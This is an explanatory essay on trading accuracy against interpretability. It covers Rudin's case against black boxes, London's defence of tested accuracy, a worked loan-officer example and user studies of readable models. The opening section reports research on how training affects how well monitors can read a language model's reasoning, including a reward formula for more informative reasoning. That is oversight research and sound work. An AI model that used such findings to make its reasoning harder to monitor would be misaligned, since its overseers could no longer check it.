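A reader that detects 80% of the influences and correctly reports no influence in 75% of the other cases scores 0.60. A reader that always suspects an influence scores zero because it gets all of the other cases wrong.

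Capability rose in most of the training runs, but its correlation with monitorability was weak and varied in sign. On mathematics, for example, it was positive for the smaller model and negative for the larger one. Monitorability usually rose early and then levelled off or fell slightly. The best score in the first 300 steps was 0.06 to 0.17 above the starting score, depending on the training data, while the next 500 steps changed the best score by between −0.04 and 0.09. Picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the early gain somewhat.

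The training data mattered more than capability. Adding a final stage of training on following instructions raised the smaller model's best score from 0.42 to 0.57 and the larger one's from 0.54 to 0.64. Training the smaller model only on instructions also made its reasoning easier to monitor, but considerably reduced its performance on other tasks.

When Xiong and colleagues doubled the maximum response length in the smaller model's maths training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, performance improved slightly but average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29. They think longer responses encourage rambling that is harder to monitor. They also warn that a high monitorability score may partly reflect close attention to the question, since answers in the more monitorable models tended to depend less on the written reasoning, as measured by attention weights.

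Shortening a model's reasoning doesn't reliably help readers, because it can remove steps they need. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS 120B to reason more briefly. On difficult science questions, its combined score for legibility and coverage fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

They then trained the shortened model to make its reasoning more informative. For each prompt, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The reward for one of them is

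[ log p(output given its own reasoning) − log(average p(output given each piece of reasoning)) ] / length of output

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three alternatives. The average of the four is 0.35, and the reward is positive because 0.8 is more than twice that. If the output is equally likely after all four pieces of reasoning, the reward is zero. The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning and limits how much the model can change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning.

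This training recovered 56.3% of the lost score and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the reduction. Anwar and colleagues report that accuracy held steady or improved on the two other benchmarks, including the competition problems. More informative reasoning therefore required longer text and extra training, but did not reduce accuracy. However, the readers in these tests were language models, as they were for Kim and Lee's translations.

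## When accuracy and interpretability conflict, which should be preferred?

The answer depends on why the bank wants an interpretable model. If it only wants fewer mistakes, it should choose the model that leads its loan officers to the best final decisions, which isn't always the more accurate one. Experiments give little support to the idea that officers decide better with a model they can understand. If the bank also owes applicants a decision they can check and challenge, it has a reason to accept some extra mistakes, and how many is a moral question.

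### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin thinks such conflicts are rare, but interpretable models have another advantage in high-stakes decisions. They make it easier for people to account for information the model leaves out. A judge deciding on bail may know that a crime was much worse than the charge suggests. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to combine it with the score somehow, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is missing. If the model were a points card, the judge could see that no line covers the seriousness of the crime and work out how much to adjust the total.

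A complicated model also gives people more chances to enter something wrongly. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks get each one wrong 1% of the time, independently, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

Rudin reports that such mistakes have sometimes determined bail hearing outcomes. Tests on carefully prepared records would miss them, so a model may be less accurate in practice than its measured accuracy.

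Rudin describes a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The model was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida.

Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. This would probably rule out COMPAS, but it gives no guidance when the black box is more accurate. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A regulator could then see the size of the gap, but would still have to decide whether it justified the black box. In 2018 Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. The best pretrained networks for tabular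 data came later, and their lead over GAMs makes it harder to assume that a bank will never have to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

### London's case for tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London reaches a different conclusion about medicine, which *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out and then criticises. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor knows why. Less accurate models put patients' health at risk, so he calls it "simply a lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler models across the board without assurance of benefits that make up for that risk.

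The comparison with drugs is strongest for a black box that has been tested the same way. A drug trial measures whether patients get better, while a test of predictive accuracy measures only whether a model's outputs match the recorded answers. A model can also predict accurately for a bad reason. Rudin describes a neural network that learned to use the word "portable" printed on x-ray images, which indicates the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Such a network could do well in one hospital and badly in another.

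An interpretable model might have revealed this problem, but there are other ways to find it. Fazelpour notes that London proposes safety measures such as checking that a model is accurate across diverse data sets. That check would reveal the x-ray network's problem as long as one of the data sets came from a hospital that used its machines differently. Reading the model can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, but only if the reader recognises it as one.

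### From accurate predictions to better outcomes

Hatherley and colleagues object to the assumption that a more accurate model will make patients healthier, though they don't want to ban black boxes from medicine. A doctor has to interpret the model's output and act on it, and experts often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well (algorithm aversion). Hatherley and colleagues cite evidence that experts do this more when the algorithm seems opaque. If doctors ignore the more accurate model, its accuracy doesn't help patients. Designers therefore have a reason to build something that doctors will use, even if the doctors' preference for interpretable models is only a prejudice.

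Doctors also want different things from a model. Some pathologists told researchers that they needed an AI system only to point out suspicious regions of an image, which they would then examine themselves. For that job, they would rather know why the system picked a region than have it be slightly more accurate.

These arguments show how a less accurate model could lead to better outcomes, but not how often it does. Hatherley and colleagues point out that there is little evidence that even the most accurate medical systems improve patient outcomes. This lack of evidence weakens the case for black boxes, but it doesn't show that patients do better with interpretable models.

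The two sides are closer than their language suggests, since London objects to a blanket preference for simpler models and Hatherley and colleagues object to one for accurate models. They differ mainly over the burden of proof. London expects anyone who gives up accuracy to show that patients gain something in return. Hatherley and colleagues think a higher accuracy score is not enough to justify the black box, because it is often uncertain in advance which model will help patients more.

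### Can the choice be made without moral values?

In the draft paper *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that in some settings developers can balance accuracy against interpretability without relying on moral or social values. Many philosophers of science think developers can't do this, because each choice risks different mistakes and somebody has to judge which are worse. Grote and Buchholz define a tradeoff as a choice between two goals that can't both be met, where each option is better than the other in some relevant way. They argue that the tradeoff can be resolved once developers specify where and why they will use a model, because either some model meets both goals or one option is clearly better as a source of knowledge.

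Suppose the bank wants to forecast next year's total defaults so that it can set aside enough money. Nobody will ask for the reasons behind any one borrower's figure, so if the ensemble is reliably more accurate, the bank should prefer it and needs no moral argument to do so. But if the bank uses the same ensemble to refuse individual applicants, it has to decide whether its purpose is only to predict default or also to give people a decision they can contest. Once the bank has specified its purpose, the choice of model follows, but specifying the purpose may already involve a moral judgement.

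Fazelpour makes a different objection, that a formal tradeoff between models may not reflect a conflict between the values people care about. The tradeoff compares error on a recorded outcome with a restriction on the model's form, and either can poorly represent the value it stands for. One healthcare model used patients' medical spending to represent their need for care, although spending was an especially unreliable guide for Black patients. A model that predicted spending more accurately would not necessarily have been better at finding the sickest people. Fazelpour also cites an experiment in which people lost trust in predictions when they learned that a simple decision tree had produced them. A bank that chose the tree to win trust would have given up accuracy without gaining that trust.

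An update that makes a model more accurate can also lead to worse decisions if it changes where the model makes errors. Suppose loan officers have learned that a model is reliable about salaried applicants, so they spend their time checking the self-employed. An update might reduce the model's total errors but add a few among salaried applicants, whom nobody is checking. The bank could be better off with a slightly less accurate update that kept the old pattern of errors.

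Fazelpour replies to London that doctors usually make the final decision, so the combined accuracy of the doctor and the model is what matters. A less accurate model can improve that combined accuracy if it helps doctors see when to overrule it.

Values still conflict in some cases. Fazelpour quotes Babic et al., who prioritize accuracy in diagnosis but would accept less of it in exchange for fair procedure when an institution is allocating scarce resources. On that view, a refused applicant is entitled to reasons they can check, even if providing those reasons leads to more wrong decisions overall.

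### How a less accurate model can lead to better decisions

Suppose the bank's officers review every recommendation. Let m be the share of applicants the model gets wrong, c the share of those mistakes that the officers correct, and w the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly overturn. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

m(1 − c) + (1 − m)w

In this invented example, the ensemble is wrong about 10% of applicants and the points card about 15%. Officers overturn 2% of correct recommendations from either. They correct 50% of the card's mistakes because they can see what it leaves out, such as a new job that starts next month, but only 20% of the ensemble's because they can't tell what information it used. In the last column, they correct 40% of the card's mistakes instead of 50%.

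| Per 1,000 applicants | Ensemble | Card, officers correct 50% | Card, officers correct 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's mistakes | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Mistakes the officers correct | 20 | 75 | 60 |
| Correct recommendations they overturn | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong final decisions | 98 | 92 | 107 |

With the card, the bank starts with 50 more mistakes than with the ensemble, but ends with six fewer if officers correct 50% of the card's mistakes. If they correct only 40%, it ends with nine more, and the ensemble is the better choice. The two models leave the same number of mistakes when officers correct 46% of the card's.

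The card needs such a large advantage because it is much less accurate. If the relative gap were like the one between EBMs and boosted trees on the TabArena leaderboard, the interpretable model would make only 104 mistakes, and officers would need to correct 23% of them, compared with 20% of the ensemble's. The bank therefore has to assume less about its officers when the accuracy gap is smaller. The officers' review barely reduces the ensemble's mistakes, since they correct 20 and introduce 18 new ones.

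### Do people notice more mistakes when they can see the model?

The example assumes that officers catch more mistakes when they understand the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. All versions almost always made the same predictions for the test apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

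In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow those predictions significantly more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments, so they would have done better, on average, by accepting its predictions.

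The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for each bathroom. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the estimates of people who could see the weights were also further from its true sale price.

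A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave much the same results. In the third, about 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned that a model existed, and then revised their estimates. This time, seeing the weights did not significantly affect how well they corrected the mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the visible model distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they warned some of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no warning. With the warning, estimates improved and the two groups no longer differed significantly. Whatever model it uses, a bank could have officers form their own view first and could flag unusual applicants for them.

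In the bank's example, these results suggest that c may be no higher for the card than for the ensemble, and could be lower, in which case the card would be worse on both counts. The results also don't show the aversion to opaque models that worries Hatherley and colleagues, since people followed the hidden model as closely as the visible one. But the participants were ordinary people who spent a short time with one model, for a flat fee of at most $2.50. Algorithm aversion is most common among experts, and a loan officer who has used the same ten-line card for years may hardly need to look at the numbers.

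The readable model helped the researchers design the test, because they could see its weight on bathrooms and knew that extra bathrooms would fool it. Most people who were looking at an apartment, rather than for faults in the model, didn't notice this flaw in its weights. The bank's card may therefore be more useful to the analysts who check it before deployment than to the officers who use it every day.

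### Professionals and readable models

For *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education group worked with models that predicted which Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The real estate group worked with models that predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. Each person saw one interpretable model, either a linear model or a decision tree, and one black box, a random forest with or without SHAP values. For each model, they predicted its output for one case and named the model's most important feature.

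Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either task, and participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. People who saw the decision tree often named its top feature as the most important, whether or not it was.

However, even participants whose black box came with no other explanation had some help, because everyone read an overview that ranked the features by importance. The study was also too small to rule out a useful difference. Each person gave one answer for each task and model, so each field supplied about 160 answers for each kind of model, and a gap of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Some participants also mistakenly thought the question about importance referred to the case in front of them. The results are good evidence that a readable form doesn't guarantee understanding, but weaker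 evidence that black boxes are just as easy to understand.

Bell and colleagues also measured predictive accuracy, and whether it conflicted with interpretability depended on the measure. In both fields, the best black box and the best interpretable model differed by only about one percentage point in overall accuracy. But assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they needed the model's top quarter to contain as many expensive houses as possible. About 85% of the houses XGBoost selected were expensive, compared with about 78% for the best interpretable model, a decision tree. Participants saw a random forest, which also scored 78%, so the study didn't measure how well people would understand XGBoost, the one black box that was clearly more accurate.

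### What the public prefers

In seven studies, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*) asked 2,475 people in the US and UK about uses of AI ranging from vaccine allocation to hiring. People generally rated interpretability as more than moderately important, even for a model that was right 90% of the time. They cared about it more when the stakes were high and when the AI allocated something scarce.

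In two of the studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, they leaned towards accuracy, and more so when stakes were high or resources scarce. The public therefore seems inclined to disagree with Rudin in the cases where she thinks interpretability matters most.

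The preference was slight, however, with the average answer in both studies only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point. When each participant saw just one combination of stakes and scarcity, the effects of both were tiny. The ends of the slider were also unrealistic, since nobody has a use for an AI that is never accurate. The answers provide little evidence about whether people would give up two or three percentage points of accuracy for a model they could understand. Nussberger and colleagues add that their instructions defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

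People who had longer to think gave different answers for different types of decision. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two UK citizens' juries, each with 18 members, that met for five days. The jurors voted on three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability, in two healthcare scenarios and two others. In healthcare they favoured accuracy, as London does. In the other scenarios they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy, partly because it gives people a chance to learn from a decision and improve their prospects. For example, a borrower who knows that a loan was refused mainly because of missed payments can try to pay on time before applying again, a benefit that the system's accuracy doesn't measure.
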